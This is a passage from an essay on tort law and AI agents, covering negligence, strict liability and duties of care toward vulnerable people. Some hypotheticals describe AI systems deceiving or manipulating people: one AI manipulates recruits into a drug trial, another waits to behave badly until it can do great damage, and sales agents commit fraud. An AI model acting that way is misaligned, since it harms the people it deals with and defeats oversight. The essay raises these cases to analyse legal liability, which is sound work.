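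Courts have not always required extra care, even when a person's vulnerability was obvious. In a 1955 North Carolina case, a guide dog stopped at a drop beside a path, and its owner stepped over the edge. The state's supreme court held that the city owed him no warning because the drop was plainly visible in daylight. It also found him negligent for not making a greater effort to protect himself.

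Courts can also expect more care from people because they are vulnerable. Lord Reid expected "a high degree of skill and care" from blind people who go out alone, and the Lords allowed street workers to assume that a blind pedestrian would be trained to use a cane. TenBroek objected that only a small fraction of blind people had that training. A Pennsylvania court went further in 1942 and held that a blind man who walked without a cane, dog or companion was automatically negligent. By 1966, nineteen American states, including Pennsylvania, had passed laws to stop courts from counting the lack of a cane or dog against a blind pedestrian.

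TenBroek also thought that judges assessed the burden incompletely. He wrote that they took the importance of trenches and cellar openings for granted and did not consider the importance of disabled people being out in the world. A court that considers only what a fence costs the electricity company ignores what society loses when blind people are kept at home. This is a general weakness of the Hand test, whose result depends on what the judge includes in each of the three quantities. The judge may leave out some of the losses of people with little influence.

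### More skill, more care

Power also matters when it takes the form of skill or knowledge. Section 12 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American common law by the American Law Institute, covers this. As *Operational Agency* (2026) paraphrases the rule, if someone has more skill or knowledge than most people, a court takes it into account when deciding whether he acted as a reasonably careful person would. A driver who knows that a certain bend ices over at dusk has to slow down there, even though a stranger to the road might not have to. *Operational Agency* applies the same rule to professional AI developers and would hold them to the standard of a prudent expert.

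Financial regulators have gone further by punishing companies for lacking adequate automated systems. *Law at the Speed of AI* recounts how they pursued Westpac, an Australian bank, and Crown, a casino company, treating that lack as a breach in itself.

In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2025) considers whether AI agents themselves should meet a higher standard of care as they become more capable. Kolt starts from a rule for human agents such as brokers and lawyers, who must show the care that agents normally show in similar circumstances, taking into account any special skills they have. By analogy, an AI agent built for a particular field should meet a higher standard in that field than a general-purpose agent doing the same work.

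Kolt finds a higher standard for specialised agents reasonable at first glance, but he sees a perverse incentive. Rich developers such as OpenAI and Google might avoid building specialised agents to escape the higher standard. Companies with less money would then build them, and the results might be less reliable and less safe. The incentive would be weaker if courts based the standard on what an agent can do. A general-purpose agent that prices pottery as accurately as a specialised one would then face the same standard, and its developer would gain nothing by calling it general-purpose.

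The rule Kolt borrows also has a more basic limit as support for the scaling claim, because it describes what an agent owes its principal rather than third parties. If the purchasing agent is an expert negotiator, the chain may be entitled to expert negotiation, which would work against the potter. Section 12 is more useful to third parties because it is part of accident law and covers care toward anyone the defendant's conduct endangers.

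Another part of agency law could conflict with the scaling claim. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Matthew Oliver, who notes that a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends on how much control the principal has. If courts applied this directly to AI, a company could reduce its liability by controlling its agents less, which would give them more freedom to act. Kolt would instead assign liability according to each company's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to repair it, both of which increase with the company's power.

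### Judging an agent that intends nothing

Some legal rules depend on what the defendant intended, which makes them hard to apply when a machine caused the harm. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that courts should hold the people and companies behind the AI agent to objective standards, such as reasonable care. In their view, these people and companies should not get "a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human agent", and a company whose AI does the work of a trusted adviser would owe its clients the highest level of care.

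According to Ayres and Balkin, the best reason for asking about a person's actual state of mind is to protect human liberty. Speakers who were liable for every honest mistake, for example, might stay silent. Current AI programs have no such liberty to protect. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, are more willing to treat an agent's conduct as intentional, and they propose factors for deciding when to do so for a particular legal purpose. This difference matters little in negligence law, because an injured pedestrian can win a claim without proving that anyone meant to hurt her.

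It is less clear whom courts should compare the agent with. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has proposed that an AI is reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average for everyone, human or AI, who does the same task, as *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) reports. This would spare courts from having to inspect the workings of the system, but an average can hide harm to a small group. Suppose that couriers pass 990 fit adults and 10 frail pedestrians:

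| | Expected harm per fit adult | Expected harm per frail pedestrian | Total for 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human couriers | £0.02 | £1.00 | £29.80 |
| Robots | £0.005 | £1.50 | £19.95 |

The robots would pass the test because they do a third less harm overall, even though they are 50% more dangerous to frail people. They would fail if the court defined the task as passing a frail pedestrian instead of delivering meals. Diamantis's proposal therefore protects the vulnerable only if courts define tasks narrowly enough. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) argues more generally that reasonable care in negligence law is a judgment about how people ought to behave, which courts cannot reach just by counting how people do behave.

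### How cautious should a careful agent be?

The Hand test is neutral about risk, so it treats a 1 in 50,000 chance of a £50,000 injury exactly like the certain loss of £1, though most people do not. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) illustrates this with two bets on a coin. One pays 10 for heads and costs 1 for tails. The other pays 1,000,010 for heads and costs 1,000,001 for tails. Both are worth 4.5 on average, but nearly everyone would see them as very different. A risk-averse agent, in the sense most relevant here, cares more about avoiding the worst outcomes than about gaining the best ones.

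A robot with this attitude would sometimes take more care than negligence law requires. Suppose the robot can avoid the frail pedestrian only by waiting at the kerb, which costs £1.20. Her expected harm is £1, so the Hand test does not require the robot to wait. If its designers made severe injuries count one and a half times as much, it would wait. This resembles the priority version, but the extra weight depends on how severe the injury would be, not on who suffers it. Frail people would benefit most because they are most likely to suffer severe injuries, but a fit adult facing an equally severe injury would get the same protection.

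Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways of choosing an agent's attitude to risk. A *proxy agent* copies its user's attitude, while an *off-the-shelf tool* has an attitude that its developer sets or tightly limits. Copying the user makes sense when the user bears the loss, for example when an assistant chooses between a safe restaurant and an exciting one that may be full. It makes much less sense on a pavement, because a customer's willingness to take risks doesn't give the robot the right to risk breaking a stranger's hip. Clatterbuck and colleagues also warn that reckless agents could expose their developers to legal, reputational and moral liability.

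Risk aversion protects only the people whose losses the agent counts. A very cautious purchasing agent that considered only the chain's worst outcomes might shift the risk to the potter by demanding that she accept late payment and pay for every breakage.

### Where the duty stops

A defendant is liable in negligence only for foreseeable harm. Courts judge foreseeability objectively, so a company cannot limit its duty by writing a risk assessment that leaves out blind people. But Kolt doubts that the requirement suits agents whose behaviour is highly unpredictable. The less a developer can predict what its agent will do, the easier it may be to argue that nobody could have foreseen a particular injury. An injured person could reply that releasing such an unpredictable agent near the public was careless, but she would have to prove it.

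Negligence law also gives much weaker protection against financial harm. Ayres and Balkin quote the Restatement's general rule, under which people ordinarily owe reasonable care when their conduct "creates a risk of physical harm". A low price for 500 bowls creates no such risk. The bereaved passenger in *Moffatt* won because Air Canada's chatbot had given him inaccurate information, but the purchasing agent can take advantage of the potter without telling her anything false. Negligence law has even more trouble addressing small losses spread over many people. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that vast numbers of agents may make rapid decisions that are individually harmless but destructive in total, and a test that examines each encounter separately could approve them all.

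Finally, negligence law gives the assistance version little support, because the rule that strangers need not rescue each other is strict. An English judge said in 1867 that nobody could sue a man merely for failing to warn someone he saw running into danger, even if he kept quiet out of spite. The Electricity Board had to protect Haley because it had dug the trench, but a neighbour who watched him walk toward it would have had no legal duty to help him.

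There are exceptions for people in certain positions, including those who control land. In 1965, a six-year-old boy got through a broken fence onto an electrified railway and was badly hurt. Under the old rule, the railway owed trespassers little more than a duty not to injure them deliberately or recklessly. In *British Railways Board v. Herrington* (1972), the House of Lords rejected that rule and held the railway liable. Lord Reid said that the duty to a trespasser should vary with the occupier's knowledge, ability and resources, so a large organisation might have to mend a fence that a poor smallholder could leave broken. Until Parliament replaced this approach with a statute in 1984, an occupier's duty of care to trespassers in English law explicitly grew with the occupier's power.

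## Why does the law sometimes impose liability without fault?

Under negligence law, a person hurt by someone careful usually gets no compensation, no matter how severe the injury or how unequal the two parties. Strict liability compensates some of these people, but courts apply it only to a short list of especially dangerous things. Their reasons for applying it are the closest the law comes to the payment version of the scaling claim.

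### From a flooded mine to a tame bear

In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords made two English mill owners pay for flooding a neighbour's coal mine, although only their contractors may have been careless. The mill owners had hired an engineer and a contractor to build a reservoir, not knowing that old mine shafts lay beneath it. The water broke through the shafts and flooded the mine. The Lords adopted Justice Blackburn's rule that anyone who brings onto his land something likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". Lord Cairns spoke of a "non-natural" use of land, which later English judges took to mean an unusual use that brings extra danger.

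American courts at first resisted the rule in *Rylands*. *The Revitalization of Hazardous Activity Strict Liability* (Nolan and Ursin, 1987) describes an 1873 case in which New York's highest court rejected it because society needed factories, dams and railways. The court thought that an injured neighbour was compensated through "the general good, in which he shares". That is poor compensation for the mine owner, who shares the benefits of industry with everyone else but bears the flood damage alone. Courts nevertheless began to hold companies strictly liable for blasting, often by stretching older doctrines. *Strict Liability for Abnormally Dangerous Activity* (Boston, 1999) reports that nearly half of American jurisdictions had accepted some version of *Rylands* by the 1930s.

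People who keep wild animals are also strictly liable, but only for harms that result from what makes the animals dangerous. *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability* (Simons, 2009) quotes an example about a tame bear. If the bear mauls someone, its keeper must pay, even if he took every precaution. But if it escapes and falls asleep on a dark road, and a careful driver runs into it, the keeper must pay only if he was negligent, because obstructing traffic isn't what makes bears dangerous. The claim that an AI agent's duty of care should scale with its power must likewise be tied to a particular way of doing harm.

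### Six factors, then two conditions

Section 520 of the American Law Institute's second Restatement, published in 1977, lists six factors for courts to weigh when deciding whether to impose strict liability. Section 20 of the third Restatement has only two main conditions. In its final wording, the activity must create "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be "one of common usage" (Steven Shavell, *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, 2018).

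Suppose a contractor blasts rock in a crowded street to lay the foundations of a hospital. The contractor takes every reasonable precaution, but a stone goes through a neighbour's roof.

| Factor in the second Restatement | The hospital blast | In the third Restatement |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | Yes | Part of the first condition |
| Harm likely to be great | Yes | Part of the first condition |
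| Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk | Yes | Part of the first condition |
| Not a matter of common usage | Yes, few people blast | The second condition |
| Inappropriate to the place | Yes, there are homes nearby | Matters only through the risk |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | Doubtful, the town needs a hospital | No longer a direct factor |

Under the second Restatement, the contractor could argue that the hospital's value counts against strict liability, but would probably lose because the other five factors favour the neighbour. Under the third, the neighbour wins more easily because both conditions hold and the hospital's value is not a direct factor. The hospital's value does not explain why one householder should pay for a share of its foundations.

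In practice, claimants rarely win. Nolan and Ursin thought that courts were reviving the doctrine, but Boston later reviewed roughly 100 decisions from 35 years and found that it had nearly disappeared. Courts usually concluded that reasonable care could have made the activity safe enough, so negligence law was sufficient. The outcome often depended on how they defined the activity. Care can make storing petrol reasonably safe, even though it can't make a leaking tank harmless, so a court that defines the activity as storage will reject strict liability. Boston's review is the better guide to what courts do, and it suggests that most injured people still have to prove negligence.

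### When an owner pays for a driver's carelessness

Florida has an unusual rule that falls between negligence and strict liability. In *Southern Cotton Oil Co. v. Anderson* (1920), an employee took a company car on a personal errand and carelessly injured someone. An employer would not normally be liable for a private trip, but the Supreme Court of Florida held the company responsible because it had entrusted its employee with a "dangerous instrumentality".

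Many courts elsewhere had refused to apply such a rule to cars, reasoning that a car is not dangerous in itself. The Florida court agreed that a car differs in this respect from a wild animal or explosives, and that in a garage it is "almost as harmless as canary birds", but it was concerned with cars on the road. It cited figures showing that cars killed five people in Chicago in 1905 and 420 in the surrounding county in 1919. In an earlier ruling in the same case, it had said that owners must accept liability "commensurate with dangers" to which they expose others.

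The rule behind that phrase does not scale with danger, although the wording suggests it does. It treats cars as dangerous enough to make their owners liable for the people who drive them, and it is no stricter for heavier cars. The owner can be liable without having done anything wrong, but as a Florida District Court of Appeal (2022) explained, the injured person must still prove fault, usually the driver's, which the law then attributes to the owner.

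The owner's liability also has a limit. In *Emerson v. Lambert* (2023), a 21-year-old driving his father's car hit a motorcyclist, who became quadriplegic. The final judgment was about $18.9 million, but a Florida statute limited the father's share to $600,000. The court noted that no other state still uses this doctrine to hold car owners liable.

The requirement of a careless driver is hard to apply when the driver is a machine. Suppose an owner sends an autonomous car to collect groceries and it hits a pedestrian. *Autonomous vehicles*, a section of Florida's traffic code, treats an engaged automated driving system as the vehicle's operator, but only under that code. A court would still have to decide whether a machine can be negligent, and by what standard. If a machine cannot be negligent, the owner may owe nothing under the doctrine, even though it was meant to stop owners from escaping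 responsibility.

In *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen propose a legal fiction called the "Computer Driver", which a court could find negligent whenever it drove less carefully than an attentive, unimpaired human would have. A Florida court that accepted the idea could then attribute the computer's negligence to the car's owner. But if the computer drove as carefully as a good human driver, the pedestrian would still get nothing under this doctrine, even if the car could have stopped sooner.

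She might sue the manufacturer instead. *SB 1616* (2026), a bill in the Florida Senate, would have blocked most such claims unless the plaintiff had clear and convincing evidence of one of a few specified failings, such as a known hardware defect or a system operating outside its intended conditions. If it had passed, she might have been unable to make either the owner or the manufacturer pay. The bill died in committee in March 2026, according to the Florida Senate.

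### The number of trips

The best-known economic argument for strict liability is that it gives people a reason to do dangerous things less often. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, points out that a driver can avoid liability for negligence by driving carefully on every trip. She has no financial reason to consider the harm that careful driving still causes, so she drives too much.

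Shavell's later article gives an example in which driving carefully costs the driver $50 in effort per trip, and each trip still causes pedestrians an average of $70 of harm. A trip is worth making only if it benefits her by more than $120. Suppose she is considering five trips, worth $150, $130, $100, $80 and $60 to her. Under negligence, she bears only the $50, so she makes all five. Under strict liability, she also pays the $70, so she makes only the first two.

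| | Trips | Benefit to driver | Cost of care | Harm to pedestrians | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | 5 | $520 | $250 | $350 | −$80 |
| Strict liability | 2 | $280 | $100 | $140 | $40 |

The driver takes equal care under both rules, but pedestrians suffer less than half as much harm under strict liability because she makes fewer trips. A court could get the same result in negligence only by finding some of the trips unreasonable, and it rarely knows what a trip is worth to a driver. Similarly, if taxi companies had to pay for every pedestrian they injured, fares would rise and people would take fewer taxis.

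Strict liability also encourages precautions that courts cannot easily check. A court may never learn how often a driver looked in her mirrors, or whether a builder should have replaced an old crane. A defendant who pays for every accident has reason to take these precautions anyway, if they cost less than the harm they prevent.

The argument also applies to victims, because pedestrians have less financial reason to avoid walking along dangerous roads if drivers pay for every injury to a careful pedestrian. Shavell proved that no liability rule based only on the parties' care and the harm done can give both sides the right incentives. Each side would have to bear the whole loss, and a rule that only moves money from one to the other cannot do that. He argues in the later article that this matters less for pedestrians because the prospect of a broken leg already makes them careful.

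Shavell's argument supports the payment version when a powerful party creates a large risk that remains after reasonable care. The argument would apply just as well to two equally strong parties that endangered each other. Payment depends on the total harm, so a company that doubles its number of vehicles should expect to pay about twice as much, even if none of them becomes more dangerous.

### Risks in one direction

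The legal scholar George Fletcher comes closer to the scaling claim because he compares the risks each party imposes on the other. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), he argued that victims have a right to compensation for injuries from non-reciprocal risks. Shavell quotes his definition of these as risks "greater in degree and different in order" from those the victim creates. A blasting company endangers passersby, who pose almost no risk to it, so on Fletcher's view it should pay when it injures them, even if it was careful.

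Two careful drivers, by contrast, endanger each other to roughly the same degree, so neither owes the other compensation for an unavoidable crash. If one drives carelessly, she imposes an extra risk that the other does not return. Fletcher can therefore explain why negligence is the right rule when people impose similar risks on each other, and strict liability the right one when a risk is one-sided. His argument is about fairness, and he considered it irrelevant whether the rule also encouraged useful behaviour.

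This differs from Parfit's Priority View, which gives extra weight to people who are badly off in absolute terms. Fletcher's principle protects a rich, healthy pedestrian from a lorry just as much as a poor one, because neither poses a comparable danger to the driver. But the principle concerns the risks that parties impose, not their power. A billionaire who walks to work has enormous power over his employees but puts other pedestrians at no special risk. The principle also doesn't help the potter with her low price, at least as American law applies it, because section 20 covers only physical harm.

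It can also be hard to tell whether a risk is reciprocal. A woman who drives to work and goes for a walk at lunch both endangers others and is endangered by them. Over a year, the risks she and other drivers impose on each other may roughly balance. But at the moment a car hits her, all the danger comes from the car. Simons notes that a great many accidents are one-sided in this narrow sense, including a crash into a car waiting at a red light. He therefore compares whole activities instead of single moments, and driving clearly imposes more risk than walking.

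The law can also give more protection to bystanders than to people who sought a benefit from the danger. If an animal escapes from a zoo and injures someone who lives nearby, the zoo is strictly liable. A visitor injured by the same animal would have to prove negligence, because she came to enjoy the animals. If the hospital had asked for the blasting on its own land and the blast damaged one of its buildings, it would have no strict liability claim.

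Shavell objects that Fletcher would sometimes reject a rule that made everyone better off. Suppose that farmers burn their fields and sometimes damage each other's crops. Each loses an average of $500 a year, which they could prevent if each spent $100 a year on a precaution that courts cannot observe. They would have a financial reason to take it under strict liability but not under negligence, so strict liability would leave each farmer $400 a year better off. Fletcher would not impose it, though, because the risks are reciprocal. The example shows that there can be a good reason for strict liability even when risks are reciprocal, but it does not challenge Fletcher's claim about non-reciprocal risks.

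### The exception for ordinary driving

Fletcher's principle fits American traffic law less well. Cars killed 5,376 pedestrians and injured about 70,000 in the United States in 2015, according to figures in Shavell's article, and pedestrians pose very little danger to people in cars. Yet an injured pedestrian generally has to prove that the driver was negligent, because driving is a matter of common usage.

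The third Restatement defends the exception on grounds of reciprocity, since the risks of a widespread activity are "imposed by the many on each other". This is plausible for collisions between cars, but Simons points out that some pedestrians never drive. The exception also covers activities whose risks are not mutual. A single company may supply all of a town's gas, and its activity still counts as common because its pipes run to most buildings, even though the residents do not endanger the company in return.

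Some economists, including the judge Richard Posner, have defended the exception differently. They presume that common activities are valuable, so people would continue them even if they had to pay for the harm. Shavell replies that a person may value driving highly and still skip an unimportant trip. Another defence is that people learn to protect themselves from familiar dangers. That may be why hedge trimmers injure few passers-by, but it doesn't justify exempting an activity that remains dangerous even when everyone takes care.

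Shavell found no equivalent exception in the other countries he examined, and notes that France and Germany usually hold drivers strictly liable to pedestrians. He argues that the American exception does the opposite of what it should. If keeping a poisonous snake were as dangerous to the neighbours as driving is to cyclists, it would make more sense to exempt the few snake owners from strict liability than the millions of drivers.

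The exception for common activities also conflicts with the claim that a duty of care should scale with power. As a dangerous activity spreads, it can injure more people, but its operators become less likely to face strict liability. Shavell objects to the exception because of its effect on accidents, and Simons objects because the fairness reasons given for it don't support it. That they agree despite starting from different concerns is good evidence that the exception is a mistake.

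### A price for injuries

Even without that exception, strict liability would not directly require anyone to treat weaker people more gently. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a robot creates an expected harm of £1 when it passes a frail pedestrian at full speed. If slowing costs 5 pence, a strictly liable operator will slow the robot to save money. If slowing costs £1.20, the operator will save money by keeping the robot at full speed and paying for any injuries. An injured pedestrian would receive compensation, but she would probably have preferred not to be injured. Shavell accepts that money often cannot make up for a serious injury, and presumably it never can for death.

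Strict liability therefore supports the precaution version only when injuring weaker people costs the defendant more. It often does, because their injuries are worse. But courts commonly base part of an award on the victim's lost earnings, so injuring some vulnerable people can cost the defendant less.

Suppose a robot has a one in five million chance of causing an injury that ends a person's working life. A 40-year-old surgeon who earns £100,000 a year and expects to work for another 25 years would lose £2.5 million. A 60-year-old cleaner who earns £20,000 a year and has five working years left would lose £100,000, and a retired person would lose no wages. Leaving aside other damages and any adjustment for future earnings, the expected cost to the operator is 50 pence for the surgeon and 2 pence for the cleaner. If slowing the robot costs 5 pence, the operator saves money by slowing it only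 for the surgeon.

Very young children have no earnings record, so a court has to estimate what they would have earned. If it relies on their parents' incomes, an injury to a poor child will cost less than the same injury to a rich child. Courts also discount money that a victim would have received far in the future. At a rate of 3% a year, a pound that a child would have earned in 20 years counts as about 55 pence today.

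Other parts of an award can work in the opposite direction. A child who needs sixty years of nursing care may receive far more than an adult with the same injury, and damages for pain need not depend on income. The problem is therefore greatest when lost earnings make up most of the claim. An operator could exploit it without knowing anyone's salary, because sending the fastest robots through poorer districts could be enough to reduce its damages bill. To avoid this, a company could have its robots minimise injuries weighted by medical severity and leave lost wages to the courts.

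## Should harm done by AI agents bring strict liability?

Two American legal scholars, Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), agree that negligence is the only kind of accident liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States, but disagree about whether it is enough. Weil would make developers pay for the harm their systems cause however careful they were, which is the scaling claim applied to payment. Ramakrishnan would keep negligence and make it easier for victims to use.

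### Dynamite, tigers and frontier models

Weil argues that courts should apply strict liability to the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, as they do to blasting or keeping a tiger. Like Shavell, he objects that courts in negligence cases examine how carefully someone acted, but rarely whether the activity was worth its danger. Weil thinks a developer that ran the usual safety tests would probably owe nothing under negligence law if a criminal then tricked its model into operating a huge internet scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

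In *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, the legal scholar Renee Henson (2024) would apply strict liability to some uses of AI but not all. Her test case is a widely used tool that selects patients for extra medical care and favours white patients over Black ones. She applies the second Restatement's six factors and concludes that using the tool is arguably an abnormally dangerous activity. The comparison with blasting is strained, because a blast injures bystanders, whereas the tool leaves people who are already ill without extra care.

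Her main reason for strict liability is that AI is unpredictable. If developers don't know how a system reaches its conclusions, a victim will struggle to prove that the developers should have foreseen the harm. But the third Restatement requires a foreseeable risk for strict liability too. A victim might meet that requirement by showing that some serious harm was foreseeable, even if the particular failure was not.

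Common usage is another obstacle to strict liability. Henson would drop that factor for AI, along with the one about whether the activity suits its location. Ramakrishnan expects the obstacle to grow as more companies build models with dangerous abilities. He adds that American courts have generally refused to apply this kind of strict liability to people who sell, rather than use, dangerous things such as guns. Legislatures could change both rules, but a judge following existing law would have trouble doing so.

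Ramakrishnan also thinks Weil underestimates negligence law. A court can find that doing something at all was careless. In 2014, for example, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. A developer who said nobody could have predicted its model's behaviour would be admitting that it had released something it did not understand. Ramakrishnan found no developer that had tried this defence, even in the lawsuits over chatbots and minors. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions.

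Ramakrishnan reports a further objection from Weil's academic work. A victim who proves that a developer skipped a safety test must also prove that the test would have prevented her injury. That may be impossible if nobody can trace what happened inside the model. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement when a defendant was clearly careless. For instance, when a company fails to warn people about a hazard, some courts let a jury presume that the victim would have heeded a warning.

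He is persuasive about what courts can do, though he accepts that they sometimes dismiss such claims before a jury hears them. The remaining disagreement is about careful developers. If a developer reasonably decides that a model's benefits justify a small risk of serious harm, and the harm happens, negligence law leaves the victim with the loss.

### Care that a machine cannot give

Cristina Carmody Tilley's *Just Strict Liability* (2022) gives a reason to compensate that victim whatever the size of the risk. People who share a space notice each other, judge from experience what others are likely to do, and change course if they are about to hurt someone. A worker demolishing a wall by hand can stop when a child wanders over. If he uses explosives instead, he cannot stop the blast for her once he has set it off. He has saved himself labour by giving up his chance to avoid hurting her, without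 her agreement. Tilley considers this a wrong even if explosives are efficient and rarely hurt anyone.

She therefore distinguishes between AI that assists a person and AI that replaces one. Someone using a driver-assistance system still controls the car, so a court should apply negligence and consider whether the driver paid attention and reacted competently. Someone who sends out a driverless car has given up that control, so strict liability should apply.

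This line fits some older decisions well. In 1907, a Georgia court refused to class cars with dynamite because the danger lay in "the ferocity of those who drive them". In 1948, California's highest court held an exterminator strictly liable for using cyanide gas, which was likely to leak however carefully he sealed the building.

The line between assisting a person and replacing one is harder to apply to a delivery robot. When a Starship robot detects a wheelchair, a human operator gives it extra attention, so the robot may only be assisting a person. It may have replaced one when it passes a blind pedestrian without recognising them. The same robot could therefore move between negligence and strict liability within one street. A company could also try to escape strict liability by assigning an operator more robots than anyone can follow, and a court would have to decide whether that operator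 could really have intervened. Tilley accepts that the boundary will get harder to find, but thinks it is useful for juries to keep looking.

A more serious difficulty is that AI agents are becoming less like dynamite. Tilley argued in 2022 that algorithms find correlations and cannot adapt to a changing situation as people do, but a robot that slows for a wheelchair already responds to someone nearby, which an explosion cannot do. If the wrong is using something that cannot notice people, it shrinks as agents improve, and it might disappear for a robot that notices children sooner than a tired courier would. If the wrong is denying people human attention, it remains, but many pedestrians would presumably choose the attentive robot over the tired courier, so it is less clear that the robot's owner has wronged them.

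### Benefits that other people receive

Ramakrishnan mostly sets aside fairness between the two parties, partly because he thinks total harm and benefit may matter more, given how large some risks from AI are. He objects to strict liability mainly because it makes a developer pay for all the harm from its model while other people receive much of the benefit.

One of his examples is a model that answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. Most people ask to avoid an overdose, but a few may use the answer to harm themselves. Suppose the answers prevent £500,000 of harm and cause £100,000, while the developer earns £20,000 from them. A strictly liable developer would lose £80,000 by answering, so it would train the model to refuse, even though answering does far more good than harm. Under negligence, the developer would owe nothing if its decision to answer was justified.

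Weil answers that if AI is worth more than the harm it does, developers and their customers should be willing to cover the cost through higher prices. That works when the people who benefit are paying customers. When they are not, he and Shavell would have the government subsidise beneficial activities separately. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the model's answers about medicine, because the developer could take the subsidy and still save money by having the model refuse to answer. The government would have to pay for particular kinds of answer, which would require expertise it is unlikely to have.

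The objection is even stronger when someone else misuses the model. A beginner might learn enough programming from a model to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. Few people would expect a human teacher to repay the victim. A general-purpose model has so many possible uses that its developer could not foresee every crime or easily insure against them all.

A legislature could limit strict liability to especially dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts it could draw the line clearly, particularly in computer security, where the same skill helps one person repair a flaw and another exploit it. Weil is more hopeful. He points out that nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder, whereas AI developers are trying to build safeguards that block only harmful uses. He is probably right about requests to design a pathogen, but much less likely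 to be right about requests to find mistakes in a program.

These objections to strict liability are much weaker for a delivery robot that runs into a child. Nobody has misused the robot, and its operator can include the cost of injuries in the delivery charge. Ramakrishnan is writing about general-purpose models, and his argument gives little reason to protect the operator of a machine that does one job for paying customers.

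### Harms too large to pay for

Liability gives a company no reason to prevent losses beyond what it can pay. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The developer can choose between three safety programmes. The table works out what each would cost the developer under strict liability, and what it would cost everyone together, in millions of dollars:

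| Safety programme | Price | Risk of catastrophe | Developer's expected loss | Total for developer | Total for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 100 | 4,000 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 50 | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 25 | 75 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 5 | 205 | 400 |

The comprehensive programme is best for everyone, but a strictly liable developer that cares only about money will choose the basic one. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule would work better, because extra care improves the developer's chance of owing nothing. If a court accepted the advanced programme as reasonable, the developer could avoid liability by spending $50 million, which is less than the basic programme's total cost of $60 million.

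His figures do not support the same conclusion for the comprehensive programme. With no precautions, the developer expects to lose only $100 million, so no threat to its assets can make it worth spending $200 million. A court applying the Hand test would still require the comprehensive programme, because it costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents a further $800 million of expected harm. The developer would then save money by choosing the basic programme and risking bankruptcy, as it would under strict liability.

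Weil would deal with this problem by charging companies before a catastrophe happens. He imagines an AI system that cannot honestly recruit enough people for a drug trial, so it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer terrible side effects. The company can afford to compensate them, but the incident shows that it deployed a system that would deceive people and might have done something far worse. Weil would make the company pay punitive damages, on top of compensation, for the catastrophe it risked.

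This works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harm up to 1,000 times the largest loss that a company could insure. If the developer in the table can pay at most $5 billion each time, there would have to be 40 near misses per catastrophe to cover the full $200 billion. With ten, the damages would cover $50 billion. A system that behaved well until it had a chance to do enormous damage might produce no near misses.

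Henson would use insurance instead. She borrows from the Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 American law under which each nuclear operator buys its own insurance. If the damage from an accident exceeds that insurance, all the operators contribute, up to a limit. This would give victims more money than one bankrupt company could. Weil objects to capping liability because a cap makes sense only if the purpose is to compensate victims. A company that has reached its limit has no financial reason to prevent further harm.

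Ramakrishnan warns that liability can even encourage recklessness, because a company facing ruin after one disaster has little left to lose and might rush out a riskier product that could earn enough to save it. In 2024 he argued that accident law was the best way to regulate AI, but he now thinks independent experts or officials must be able to check developers' work before anyone is hurt. Weil would also consider government approval of new systems if near misses turned out to be rare. Their disagreement about liability therefore matters most for injuries a company can afford to pay for.

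### Reasons not to look

A company that studies the dangers of its product may create evidence for the people who later sue it. Makers of toxic substances have long had this incentive to avoid testing. Ramakrishnan thinks the incentive is especially worrying in AI, because society relies on a few developers to discover what their own systems might do.

Under strict liability, a developer cannot use its careful research as a defence, but the research may still help a victim prove what caused her injury. Ramakrishnan considers a developer deciding whether to publish a model for anyone to download. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, its records may show that a criminal used the model in an attack, which victims will find harder to prove if the model is published. Negligence law partly offsets this incentive to publish, because a jury might decide that publishing the model was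 careless, but strict liability does not.

Negligence creates a different problem, because a memo showing that the company knew about a danger can prove that it was careless and lead to punitive damages. Strict liability makes proof of carelessness less important but does not remove punitive damages. Ramakrishnan concludes that each rule is worse in one respect. Weil's proposal could add to the problem, because a company that investigated how close it came to a catastrophe would help a court calculate the punishment.

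Negligence suits also make information public, because a victim who has to prove carelessness will look for internal warnings and skipped tests. Publicity about these may hurt a company more than the damages do. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that fail to investigate or disclose harmful incidents.

### A negligence rule for malfunctions

Ramakrishnan's alternative changes both whom developers must protect and what victims must prove. Negligence law rarely covers purely financial loss, so a company that carelessly releases an AI sales agent may owe nothing to a customer the agent cheats. He compares this with a stock trader who lets his parrot escape. Someone who loses money by following the parrot's investment tips cannot sue the trader, and existing law does not clearly distinguish the two cases.

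He therefore argues that courts should recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or serious deliberate wrongs if a person did them. Examples include fraud, or a shop's agent locking in an innocent customer it has wrongly flagged as a thief. The developer would still be liable only if it had been careless.

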